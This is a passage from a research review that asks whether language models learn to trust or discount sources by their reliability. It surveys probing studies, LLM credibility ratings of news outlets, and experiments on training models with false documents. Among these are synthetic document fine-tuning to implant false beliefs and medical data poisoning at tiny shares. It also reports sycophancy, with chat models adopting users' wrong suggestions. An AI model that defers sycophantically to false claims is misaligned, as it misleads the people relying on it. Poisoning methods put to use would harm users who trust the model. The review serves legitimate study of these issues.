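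A model that matched frequencies in this kind of text would learn separate frequencies for each style of writing, so it would continue most pages much as the persona hypothesis predicts. The two views make different predictions about subjects a site has never covered, because a model that only matches frequencies would have no earlier claims from the site to match.

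## Whether models recognise kinds of source without labels

Before a model can apply a site's record to a new subject, it has to recognise that a page comes from that site or from others like it. Of the four views, only the persona view and the view that models learn which sources are worth remembering require this ability. Both of these source-based views would be hard to defend if models couldn't tell kinds of source apart. Showing that models can do so wouldn't rule out the frequency view, however, since it allows for different frequencies in different styles of writing.

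### Clusters without labels

Aharoni and Goldberg (2020) ran an early test on real text in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*. They took 2,000 English sentences from each of five collections: film and television subtitles, documents from the European Medicines Agency, EU legislation, translations of the Koran, and software manuals and menus. For each sentence, they averaged a model's last-layer activations over all the tokens to get one vector. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture to the vectors without using the collection labels. This method treats the data as k overlapping clouds of points and estimates how likely each sentence is to belong to each cloud.

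To score the result, the researchers named each cluster after the collection that supplied most of its sentences and counted how many sentences fitted the name:

purity = (sentences from the main collection of their cluster) / (all sentences)

With five collections of equal size, purity can't fall below 20%.

| Method | 5 clusters | 10 clusters | 15 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 80.6% | 89.0% | 89.9% |
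| BERT-base | 87.7% | 88.0% | 88.4% |
| GPT-2 | 70.3% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| word2vec | 53.7% | 68.1% | 73.4% |

BERT and RoBERTa learn by filling in missing words, so they use the text on both sides of a word. GPT-2 predicts the next token, as current chatbots do, so it is the most relevant model here. With five clusters, it scored 70% or 38%, depending on whether the researchers first reduced the vectors to their main dimensions of variation. The older word2vec gives each word the same vector in every context but still reached 73%, so vocabulary alone explains a good deal of the separation.

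In the five-cluster run with BERT, misplaced sentences were about half as long as average. The software cluster contained 597 sentences from other collections, more than half of which included numbers. The subtitles cluster contained 372 sentences from other collections, mostly with personal pronouns or question marks, as in conversation. A line of film dialogue in which a character introduces himself as high priest of the boars went into the Koran cluster, and a line of EU law about viruses went into the medical cluster.

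These groupings make sense by topic and style, but they don't match the sources. The five collections also differ so much in subject that the experiment can't show whether a model recognises the source or only the subject. Telling a cancer charity from a shop selling miracle cures is harder than telling the Koran from a software manual, because the charity and the shop share much of their vocabulary.

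### Genre, grammar and style

Recent studies mostly use probes on larger models. *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025) trained linear probes to identify a text's genre from the activations of Mistral-7B, an open model. Accuracy increased in deeper layers but differed greatly between the two datasets. The researchers expect probes to do better when genres differ more, which suggests that a site imitating a newspaper would be hard to distinguish from a real newspaper's site.

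A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself, even if the model doesn't represent the property being tested. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026), which looks for an author's nationality in academic prose, lists the usual precautions, including control tasks that measure how much a probe can learn by itself. The genre probes passed a check of this kind.

Probes can accurately detect grammatical errors, a sign of careless writing, from a language model's internal representations. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on BLiMP, a standard set of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and tested them on a separate synthetic set. The probes reached an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98 on each of six open models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families.

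Models may also represent a clue about the writer without using it. *It's How You Ask* (2026) tested a chat version of Llama-3.2-3B on 1,034 prompts, each signed with a name and written in two styles, one associated with women's writing and one with men's. Probes distinguished the styles with over 96% accuracy up to the last layer. The activations also encoded the name's gender, but only the style affected the model's answers. By analogy, a model might represent the publisher named in a byline but still follow the page's style when continuing the text.

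Pretraining experiments also offer some indirect evidence. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that including a document's web address sped up training, but labelling its topic, format or educational quality did not. Perhaps the topic and format labels did not help because the model had already inferred that information from the text. However, the labels may instead have been too coarse. The address may also help by grouping pages rather than by identifying a publisher, since Gao and colleagues got a similar benefit from unreadable, hashed addresses.

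### What models know about news outlets

Several research teams have tested whether chat models recognise reliability itself, by asking them about news outlets and comparing the answers with professional ratings. The largest comparison is Yang and Menczer's *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023), which in its revised version covers 7,523 news sites and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The prompt gave only a site's domain name and asked for a credibility rating from 0 to 1, or −1 if the model had no knowledge of the site.

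On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the average rank correlation between the models' ratings and the experts' was 0.50, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The models' ratings correlated much more strongly with each other, at 0.79. Yang and Menczer suggest that the models summarise descriptions of the sites from their training data, and that their ratings are similar because they probably share much of that data. This would also explain why the models declined to rate unpopular sites more often than popular ones. Some errors came from the site's name, as when five models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's.

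If this explanation is right, a model learns that InfoWars is unreliable from the many pages that say so, and needn't learn anything from the falsehoods on InfoWars itself. The source-based views are about how a model treats a source's own text, so showing that it has learned the source's reputation isn't enough to support them. An inaccurate rating also doesn't prove that the model fails to recognise a site's text. If its training text didn't include web addresses, the model could learn a site's style and habitual errors without connecting them to the site's domain name.

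Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, gave six models the text of 2,286 homepages and compared their ratings with those of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The models' ratings matched NewsGuard's for 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets, but two models also rated about a third of the reliable ones unreliable. The homepage text added little to the web address. Google's Gemini scored an F1 of 0.86 with the homepage and 0.78 with the address alone, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 and 0.77. Homepages usually name the outlet, so even the scores with homepage text don't show how well a model would judge the same text from an unknown publisher.

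*News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) found closer agreement when it tested three models on 47 American and German outlets. The models' ratings correlated with those of Media Bias/Fact Check, another rating organisation, at between 0.80 and 0.93. Yang and Menczer found no clear link between a site's popularity and how accurately models rated it, so the outlets being well known may not explain this agreement. A simpler possibility is that the models had seen these ratings in their training data. One model cited Media Bias/Fact Check by name 88 times when explaining its ratings, and the researchers warn that they can't distinguish an evaluation from a remembered rating.

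### Political bias in the ratings

Yang and Menczer found that seven of the nine models significantly favoured left-leaning sites, relative to the experts' ratings. Loru and colleagues found that models misjudged reliable right-leaning outlets as unreliable more often than other reliable outlets. They suspect that extremist rhetoric and misinformation often occur together in training data, which leads models to rate legitimate outlets with similar vocabulary as unreliable. If so, the models are wrongly treating similar language as evidence of inaccuracy.

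Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that models may look left-leaning because they agree with experts, whose ratings of American outlets are closer to Democrats' opinions than to Republicans'. But this can't explain the other two results, because both teams measured bias as a departure from expert ratings.

The ratings also changed with the role in the prompt. When Yang and Menczer told the models to identify as Republicans, all nine favoured right-leaning sites. Models therefore seem to have learned what different groups think of an outlet and can report any of these opinions. Andreas's account of language models would predict this.

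### A credibility signal for news brands

A rating alone doesn't show what inside the model produced it. In *Brand-as-Memory* (July 2026), Liao and Cao looked for the cause in vision-language models, which process images as well as text. They made screenshots of six articles on uncontroversial subjects, such as a reservoir and a telescope, and put the names of eight outlets on them. Four outlets had high professional ratings (the *New York Times*, Reuters, the *Guardian* and the BBC) and four had low ones (the *Daily Mail*, the *Daily Mirror*, the *Sun* and the *National Enquirer*).

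For each screenshot, the researchers asked whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source and compared the model's scores for the two possible answers:

credibility = score for "Yes" − score for "No"

The difference is a log-odds, so each point multiplies the odds of "Yes" by about 2.7. In the main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the *New York Times* scored +6.32, or about 550 to 1 in favour, and the *National Enquirer* scored −4.59, or about 100 to 1 against. The ranking of the outlets correlated at 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, but with only eight outlets the confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.

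The high-rated outlets always had a broadsheet layout and the others a tabloid one, so layout may account for part of the gap between the groups. It can't explain the six-point difference between the *Daily Mail* and the *National Enquirer*, which had the same layout.

The model gave the *Daily Mail* a score of +1.48, although Media Bias/Fact Check rates the paper's credibility as low. It also wrongly ranked the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*, which has the better professional rating, and the BBC below the *Guardian*.

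To find where the judgement arises, Liao and Cao used activation patching. They ran the model on an article under the *Daily Mail*'s name and copied its activations at the last token, one layer at a time, into a run on the same article under the *National Enquirer*'s name. They measured the effect as

transfer = (patched score − *Enquirer* score) / (*Mail* score − *Enquirer* score)

so 0 means that the patch changed nothing and 1 means that it carried over the whole difference. Transfer stayed near zero through about the first 60% of the 28 layers and jumped to 0.37 at layer 19. By layer 21, the patch was enough to change the sign of the score. A second model, InternVL3-8B, showed the same jump at the same relative depth.

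Liao and Cao conclude that the model forms its credibility judgement at layers 19 to 21. However, their patch replaces activations only at the last token, where the model produces its answer, so it shows when the judgement reaches that token. The model could have computed the judgement earlier, while processing the masthead.

Steering gives more direct evidence that the model rates outlets on a common scale rather than judging each one separately. With a sparse autoencoder at layer 20, the researchers found one feature that is active for high-rated outlets and another for low-rated ones. Adding the low-credibility feature to *New York Times* articles lowered their score by 3.63, and adding the high-credibility feature to *National Enquirer* articles raised theirs by 1.62. The low-credibility feature also shifted the scores of seven outlets that the researchers had not used to find it, including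 NPR and InfoWars, by 61% as much as it shifted the eight they had used.

### Masthead against evidence

Liao and Cao then made two versions of each article with the same facts. The well-sourced version cited named people and public records, while the "red-flag" version relied on anonymous sources and sensational phrasing. The table shows average credibility scores, with the top-left figure calculated from the reported effect of better sourcing.

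| Outlets | Well-sourced version | Red-flag version |
|---|---|---|
| High-rated | +4.9 | +1.6 |
| Low-rated | −1.0 | −4.2 |

Better sourcing raised the score by just over three points for both groups, too little to make up for the difference between the outlets. By the researchers' measure, the outlet counted about 1.8 times as much as the evidence, and it outweighed the evidence in five of the seven models they tested. A named author or a quoted authority made little difference except in the largest model, where the author's name counted about half as much as the evidence.

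The paper treats this as misplaced deference, but the question was about the source, and the masthead is a good reason to call the *New York Times* a credible source even when the article under it is bad. When the researchers asked whether an article cited specific named sources, the model relied on the content and almost ignored the outlet. Telling the model to judge by the evidence and disregard the outlet removed 89% of the masthead's advantage.

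### A false article in good prose

Imagine a false article about a vaccine, written in the polished style of a medical magazine, and a true forum post about the same vaccine, full of spelling mistakes and with no references. Suppose that polished health articles are right 90% of the time and careless posts 60% of the time. A model that has learned only these rates will give the article's claim a probability of 90% and the post's 60%. Those are good estimates for each kind of page, but in this case the model gives the false claim a higher probability than the true one.

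The clusters and the probes for genre, grammar and style show that models can recognise kinds of source without labels. Under the persona hypothesis, this might be enough to identify truthful sources, since style is one of the features they could share. But the model would group a skilled forger with the truthful sources.

A source's name lets a model use what it has learned about that source's reputation. This would help if the polished article came from a site notorious for health scares. It doesn't help with an anonymous post or a new website, and it makes a wrong judgement more likely if the forger copies the Reuters masthead. The outlet ratings and the news-brand study show that models learn outlets' reputations, and Liao and Cao show that this knowledge can change a model's judgement. These findings don't establish which page a model would believe if it were given both.

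To show that models distinguish accurate sources from inaccurate ones, an experiment would have to vary accuracy while keeping style and reputation the same. Researchers could invent two publications with similar prose and unfamiliar names, make one more accurate on subjects the model knows, and then test which one the model treats as more likely to be right about a new subject. The random tags of Krasheninnikov and colleagues come closest, but their sources consisted of one-line definitions. Existing quality labels wouldn't be a substitute, because they don't measure accuracy alone. The document-quality probes in *Beyond URLs* use scores of educational value, and a well-taught lesson can still be wrong. NewsGuard's professional ratings of outlets also take editorial standards and transparency into account.

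A model could still judge the vaccine article better than it would from style and reputation alone if it knew enough about vaccines to notice that the article contradicts itself or the established facts. This would be the kind of checking Ravfogel and colleagues describe. It fails when the false claim is new to the model and fits everything else the model has learned, which is also when a reliable guide to sources would be most useful.

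## Whether models discount false documents while training on them

A model that weighs sources by their record should learn a false claim less strongly when it comes from a site that is often wrong. If learning depends on exposure instead, the claim's frequency and its fit with what the model already knows should matter. Researchers have trained models on false or conflicting documents and tested what the models learned. Most of these experiments vary the amount of false text or the kind of claim, and only a few vary the apparent source.

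### Conflicting biographies

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, varied the style of the documents. They invented 1,000 people and gave each person two sets of details, with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, majors and employers. One set appeared in one style, such as a newspaper's, and the other in a different style, such as a novel's. Each set appeared in five differently worded texts. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on these texts. Because the people were invented, the model's earlier training data contained no information about them that would favour either version.

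After five passes through the data, the researchers showed the model pairs of short, plain statements, one from each version, and calculated

score(A, B) = (pairs in which the model gives A's statement the higher probability) / (all pairs)

A score of 50% means no preference. The last column of the table averages the published scores for the four details other than birth date.

| Comparison (score for the first style) | All details | Birth date | Other four details |
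|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% | 80.1% | 59.9% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% | 75.5% | 58.4% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% | 77.6% | 56.5% |
| Scientific report against social media | 59.1% | 76.0% | 55.0% |
| Correct against poor spelling | 59.5% | 74.5% | 55.7% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Social media against novel | 50.2% | 52.9% | 49.5% |

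The model favoured formal styles over informal ones and showed no preference between two formal styles or between two informal ones. It also learned formal texts faster when nothing contradicted them. Among Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with size, reaching 77.3% at 6.9 billion parameters. Two Chinese models trained on Chinese versions of the texts scored 57.2% and 60.1%.

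This is the best evidence that models trained on ordinary web text learn more from some kinds of document than from others. But the effect is modest, and birth dates account for much of it. The score also records only which version won each comparison, so it doesn't show how much more strongly the model stored the formal one.

When Li and colleagues wrote the test statements in the style of a novel, the model still favoured newspapers over novels 64.8% of the time, so resemblance to the test doesn't fully explain the preference. However, the score for birth dates fell from 80.1% to 57.0%, while the score for majors rose from 63.7% to 83.5%. If the model were discounting novels as a source, it should have discounted their facts by about the same amount however the test was worded. The spelling result also has a simpler possible explanation. Misspelled words break into unusual tokens, which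 could make a text harder to learn from even if the model draws no conclusion about its author.

### Where the preference comes from

Li and colleagues propose that models learn which features of a text predict agreement with the rest of the training data, and then learn more from texts that have those features. Models would learn more from newspapers, for example, because other documents tend to support their claims.

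To test this, they created two groups of newspapers with invented names and began each newspaper's biographies with "According to" and its name. For some people, the training data contained conflicting biographies from the two groups, plus neutral biographies supporting one version or the other. For the rest, it contained only the two conflicting biographies. The model favoured neither version for this second set of people when the neutral biographies of the first set supported both groups equally. When most of the neutral biographies supported one group, the model favoured that group's version for the second set too, and did so more strongly as the majority grew.

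The experiment also worked with a much subtler cue. Every biography came from the same fictional newspaper, and the two groups differed only in whether the volume number was above or below 1,000. Like the tag experiments of Krasheninnikov and colleagues, this result shows that a model can apply a source's record to new claims, although the record here is the source's agreement with the majority rather than its accuracy.

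The researchers then changed the preference for newspapers over novels. It disappeared when they added equal support for both styles, and reversed when the support favoured novels by nine to one. This shows that consistency can alter a preference a model acquired in pretraining, but not that consistency created the preference. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no experiment during pretraining because of the cost. They also didn't measure whether newspapers agree with the rest of the pretraining data more than novels do. Models might prefer newspapers because a fictional character's birthday rarely helps them predict any other document.

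### False text about familiar facts

Misinformation often contradicts something a model has already learned. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested this case in *Layer of Truth* by continuing the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 general-knowledge questions. Each question had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, such as "puck" and "ball" for what hockey players hit. The texts imitated social media, encyclopedias, news, forums and academic writing, and stated their answers confidently. The researchers varied the share of texts that gave the wrong answer.

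The researchers classed the models' answers as correct, false or ambiguous. They also subtracted the model's score for the first token of the false answer from its score for the first token of the correct one. A negative result means the model favours the false answer.

| Share of false texts | False answers, across model sizes | Average score difference, 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
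| 10% | 5–9% | +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 27–33% | −1.5 |
| 90% | Over 55% | −4.5 |
| 100% | Over 55%, at most about 64% | −7.3 |

These results are less dramatic than the abstract's claim that false shares of 50% to 100% flip more than 55% of answers. An earlier abstract of *Layer of Truth* says that "minimal" exposure is enough.

The answers are close to what frequency matching would predict. With 10% false texts, the 3-billion-parameter model gave 64% correct answers, 8% false ones and 28% ambiguous ones. Of the unambiguous answers, 11% were false, almost the same as the share of false texts. With equal amounts of true and false text, the average score difference was −1.5, which corresponds to the false token being about 4.5 times as likely as the correct one, even though the model's earlier knowledge should have favored the correct one. Results varied widely between questions, but the average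 gives little sign that the model was discounting the false texts.

A model's preferences usually stayed stable for a while, then moved quickly to the false answer. When all the training texts were false, the shift became visible after about 1,000 training steps. In the larger models, the change was concentrated in the last layers. For example, when asked which animal runs fastest, the 3-billion-parameter model favoured "cheetah" over "tiger" for about the first 26 of its 36 layers, then switched to "tiger".

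Churina and colleagues restored the correct preference in up to 56.8% of cases by copying activations from a clean version of the model into the poisoned one, most effectively in the late layers. This doesn't show that the poisoned model still encoded the correct answer, because the clean model's late-layer activations may already contain it.

Early in training, models also gave coherent reasons for their false answers. One wrote that helium's atomic number is 4 because it has four protons. Later the explanations became repetitive, and one model wrote "5 × 6 = 25" ten times in a row. Such narrow training evidently damaged the models in other ways, although they had begun to shift towards false answers much earlier.

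The exposure was also extreme, since the training text contained only statements about the test questions and a full run could include roughly 900 texts per question. The results combine all five styles, so they can't show whether a false forum post did less harm than a false encyclopedia entry. But they do show that a large amount of contradictory text can mislead a model even about facts it already knew.

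### Which implanted facts take hold

*Believe It or Not* examines in more detail which false claims a model accepts. Its method, synthetic document fine-tuning, starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which a false claim is true. A language model then lists types of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. It generates ideas for each type, writes the documents, and critiques and revises them. For each of 24 false claims, the researchers mixed 40,000 of these documents, about 500 tokens each, with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned a separate copy of a chat version of Llama-3.3-70B on the mixture.

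They measured depth of belief in three ways:

- Generality is whether the model uses the claim in related tasks. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- Robustness is whether the model keeps the claim when challenged. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim over four turns.
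- Internal representation is whether probes trained on ordinary true and false statements classify the implanted claim as true.

Most of the claims passed most of these tests. The probes usually classified the implanted claim as true and the fact it replaced as false. Longer reasoning didn't do much to make the models reject the claims. A Qwen model trained on the cake claim wrote that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F. By contrast, models given a false claim only in their instructions often abandoned it in debate. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that training models to accept facts stated in a prompt strengthened those beliefs, but they still held up less well under pressure than beliefs from training on documents.

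How well a claim took hold depended on how plausible it was to begin with.

| Type of false claim | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Even a stricter probe couldn't distinguish it from a truth |
| Event the training data covers | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | The stricter probe missed three of five |
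| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly robust, but the stricter probe detected it |
| Flagrant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Fragile, and the stricter probe detected it |

For the stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in a smaller Llama model and looked for a single direction that separated true from false across these claims and other facts. If a probe based on such a direction detects a false claim, the model doesn't necessarily disbelieve it. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have detected those words instead.

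The model only partly believed the gravity claim. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. Across all 24 claims, the probability the original model had given to the false answer explained about 60% of the variation in most measures of success. This is strong evidence that the model resists false claims based on prior knowledge, which doesn't require it to judge who wrote the documents.

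### Changing only the apparent source

*Believe It or Not* also varied how credible its synthetic documents looked, which it presents as a check on implicit meta-learning. In one version, every person and institution was real and well known; another used believable fictional ones, and a third removed names and affiliations. None of these changes affected how well the models learned the false claims.

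Replacing technical language in the documents with everyday language weakened the model's belief in the false claim on some tests. This fits the preference for formal text that Li and colleagues found, but the rewriting often made the documents more generic too. The drop was clearest on a test that used highly technical language, so the model may have had trouble connecting the documents' everyday wording to the test. Making the documents more consistent and more direct about the false claim strengthened belief much more than making them realistic did.

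This is the most direct evidence against discounting by source, but none of the versions attributed the claim to a source with a bad reputation, such as InfoWars. A model could learn equally from a famous university and an unnamed one and still learn less from a site it associates with hoaxes. The large number of documents could also hide a small discount. Models typically came to believe a false claim after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, though they believed flagrant errors less after the same number, so a source half as persuasive might have caught up by 40,000.

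Li and colleagues' experiment was better suited to revealing a preference, because every formal text conflicted with an informal one. In the synthetic-document experiment, the fine-tuning data contained no systematic set of documents contradicting the false claim. The two results are compatible if style affects which of two conflicting claims a model favours but has little effect when thousands of documents make the same claim.

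### Medical misinformation in small amounts

Half of the documents in that fine-tuning data asserted the false claim, a far larger share than on the web. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested much smaller shares by replacing some of the text in the Pile, a varied and widely used training collection, with medical misinformation written by a language model. Models trained with 0.001% of the tokens replaced were more likely to repeat medical errors, but they scored as well on standard medical benchmarks as models trained on the original data.

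According to TechSpot, a technology news site, the study covered 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The larger doses of false articles, 0.5% and 1%, also increased harmful answers on medical subjects the articles did not discuss. At the smallest dose, more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information, but that figure is hard to interpret without the error rate of a model trained on clean data. TechSpot describes the doses as shares of the information about a topic, while the study's abstract gives the smallest one as a share of all training tokens.

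Replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation from 2,000 articles increased harmful content by 4.8%, according to a passage from the study that Tangermann quotes in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*.

The 2,000 false articles were a tiny share of all the text but a much larger share of the text about vaccines, which is the share that matters on the frequency view. The Pile contained over 14 million references to the 60 topics, or more than 230,000 per topic on average, so if vaccines were typical, the false articles would still have been a small minority. A model that followed frequency would then give slightly more false answers, which is roughly what happened. The result is therefore evidence against strong filtering of false text, but it can be explained without assuming that false articles have any special influence.

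The effect on other medical subjects is harder to explain by frequency alone. A model might have learned to assign a higher probability to errors in medical writing in general, as the persona hypothesis predicts. It might also have learned a style of medical answer that makes errors more likely.

These false articles weren't written to look unreliable, and NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, describes one as a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. A model that had learned to trust medical papers would be especially likely to accept a claim in this format. The experiment can't show how it would treat the same claim in a misspelled forum post. Later training doesn't necessarily remove what a model has learned from false documents. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) found that false or biased comparisons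 making up 0.1% of pretraining data still affected models after chatbot training.

### Separating the source from the claim

A model can resist a false document because it distrusts the source or because it already knows better. A simplified formula separates the two:

L = a + w × n

Here L is the log-odds the model gives the false answer over the true one after training, a is the log-odds before training, n is the number of documents asserting the falsehood, and w is each document's effect on the log-odds. Prior knowledge lowers a, and discounting by source reduces w.

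Suppose a is −6 for a flagrant error and −2 for a plausible one, and every thousand documents add 2. The flagrant error then needs 3,000 documents to reach even odds, and the plausible one needs 1,000. If the model discounted the source by half, the flagrant error would need 6,000 and the plausible one 2,000. *Layer of Truth* found sudden shifts, so real learning is less regular than this, and prior knowledge could also change the effect of each document. An experiment therefore has to compare the same claim from different sources.

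Researchers could also run this test by inventing two publishers that write alike but differ in accuracy on well-documented facts, and mixing their articles into ordinary pretraining text. Both publishers would then make claims about new subjects. The researchers would randomly assign each claim to one publisher and include it anywhere from once to thousands of times. In a second training run, they would swap which publisher is more accurate, so that any effect of the names would cancel out. They would then ask about the claims in several forms without mentioning either publisher.

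If a model resists false statements only because of what it already knows, it should learn equally well from both publishers about subjects it has never encountered. If it also discounts documents by source, it should learn less from the inaccurate publisher, whether the statements are true or false.

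## Whether false context makes models answer falsely

False statements in a model's prompt can also change its answers, without changing its parameters. If the model infers from them that the text's author is unreliable, it should become less accurate on other questions, including those about other subjects.

Suppose the rates in the earlier example of reliable and unreliable sources hold for every subject. The mixture formula then implies that one false statement on a page lowers the chance that its author is reliable from 80% to 18%, and the probability that the next claim is true from 78% to 25%. A second false statement lowers the probability of a true claim to 11%. Real sources differ less sharply, so the drop should be smaller, but a false statement on one subject should still make true claims on other subjects less likely.

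A model may also give more false answers after false context for reasons that don't require it to judge the author's reliability. It may copy a wrong answer, or a pattern of wrong answers, from the prompt. It may treat a series of wrong answers as a task and continue it. Or it may defer to a user who seems to believe something false.

### Correct and incorrect demonstrations

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) ran the best-known experiment on this question in *Overthinking the Truth*. They tested eight base models and three instruction-tuned ones on 14 text-classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence or the topic of a news story. Each prompt had up to 40 demonstrations before the test item. The researchers used correct labels in one version and permuted them in another, so that every sports story in a prompt might be labelled "business" and every business story "technology".

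GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 percentage points less accurate after 40 demonstrations with permuted labels than after 40 with correct labels. The gap was 12 points when half the labels were correct and 15 when the labels were random. On most tasks, the gap widened with more demonstrations. The errors weren't just random, because on tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J also became about twice as likely to choose the specific wrong label that the permutation assigned.

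To see where the wrong answer came from, the researchers used the logit lens, which passes the activations at an intermediate layer directly to the model's output step. This gives the answer the model would have produced if it had stopped at that layer. In GPT-J's early layers, accuracy was similar after correct and incorrect demonstrations. On all but two tasks, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14. From there, accuracy kept improving after correct demonstrations but fell after incorrect ones, a decline the researchers call overthinking.

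Removing all of GPT-J's layers after the 16th raised its average accuracy after permuted labels from 37.4% to 47.7%. Its accuracy after correct labels fell only from 65.5% to 64.0%. Removing only those layers' attention heads, which move information between tokens, worked almost as well. But more than half of the accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels remained, and in the larger GPT-NeoX, removing the late layers raised accuracy by less than a percentage point.

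Halawi and colleagues then looked for heads that copy false labels. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier match for the current text and makes whatever followed it more probable. A *false induction head* does this with classes of item. When the prompt has labelled tomato, garlic and kale as sports and the test item is beet, the head attends to the label "sport" after the other vegetables and promotes it. The researchers scored each head by

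attention to labels of items in the same class − average attention to labels of items in each other class

and removed the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total. They chose the heads using only the toy task with vegetables, yet removing them closed 38.9% of the gap on average over the 14 real tasks, with little loss of accuracy after correct demonstrations. Removing five random heads barely helped.

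### Why copying is enough

These results support the idea that GPT-J has a better answer available midway through its computation and that later layers move the model towards the false one. The arithmetic network of Joshi and colleagues behaved similarly, in that it seemed to compute both answers before choosing one.

These results don't show that GPT-J had inferred an unreliable author. The heads' score depends on whether two items belong to the same class, not on whether the label is false. A head that repeats the label of similar items would get a high score, and it would reproduce a false label without representing it as false. The figures for half-correct and random labels don't distinguish copying from inference either, because a model would make fewer errors when fewer labels are wrong whether it copied the labels or had inferred an author who is wrong half the time.

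The five heads account for less than half of the gap, so an inferred author could still contribute to the rest. However, later work has found more ways that models copy. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) identified two more groups of heads involved in handling false demonstrations. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) found heads that copy meanings instead of exact words. Models also use these heads to translate. A model could therefore pick up a false claim from its prompt and repeat it in other words.

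Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave inverted labels to eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Their accuracy fell, but none of them learned to use the flipped meanings consistently. These results are somewhat harder to explain as the model following an apparent task, because a model following a label-swapping task should eventually swap the labels reliably.

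### Base models and a stated wrong answer

In the simplest kind of false context, someone states a wrong answer to the question itself. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested this on 13 versions of open models from five families, including each family's base model. They inserted one sentence before a multiple-choice question and measured

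push = lead before the sentence − lead after it

where the lead is the log-odds of the model's own answer over the option named in the sentence. The answer can switch to that option only if the push is at least as large as the original lead.

Every base model shifted towards the named option. But the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which doesn't endorse B, had between half and all of the effect of a statement that a professor had chosen B. A large part of the shift therefore came from models copying the letter just because it appeared in the prompt.

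One of the inserted sentences attributed the answer to a stranger who gets such things wrong almost every time. If that stranger is right 5% of the time on questions with four options, and errs evenly among the others, the log-odds of the named option against another should change by

ln(0.05 / (0.95 / 3)) ≈ −1.8

so a model that took the description at face value would move away from the stranger's answer. None of the models did. In the base models, the stranger's claim had about the same effect as a bare mention, and later training reduced its influence only slightly. So even when the prompt states outright that a speaker is unreliable, base models of this size make little use of it. They might still respond to unreliability that they infer from false statements, but this makes it less likely.

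Instruction training also makes models more likely to abandon correct answers when challenged. When Yao and colleagues replied to correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models they could test mostly kept their answers. The released instruction-trained models gave up more than half of the answers they had held least firmly. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) also found that base models were steadier under disagreement, but it found no clear difference between base and instruction-tuned models when a question contained a false presupposition.

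*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared attention heads that retrieve a stated opinion in Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction training. The ten strongest early heads in the tuned model had more than twice the effect they had in the base model. Choosing heads for their strength in the tuned model exaggerates that difference, but they already had some effect in the base model.

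Later training also increases the lead of a model's answer over the alternatives, by a factor of about two to twenty. A released model may therefore change fewer answers than its base model even though the false claim shifts it just as far toward the false answer. A low rate of changed answers on a benchmark doesn't show that the model recognised the context as unreliable.

### Deference to the user

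A chat model that accepts a user's mistake could be trying to please the user. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this on GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions the models could answer and added a claim supporting a plausible wrong option. The models followed these claims whether they came from the user or another speaker. The models also followed the user's claim about as often when told that only a private grader would see the answer as when told that the user would see it.

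This is good evidence that the models don't work out whom they need to please each time they answer. They could still have a habit of agreeing that began with training on user approval, because a habit can persist when no user is watching.

The models that resisted users also resisted other sources. In a test where half the suggested answers were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of those from sources described as reliable. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Removing a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models also made those models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. Deference to users therefore seems to be partly a general tendency to accept information in the prompt.

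### True statements that mislead

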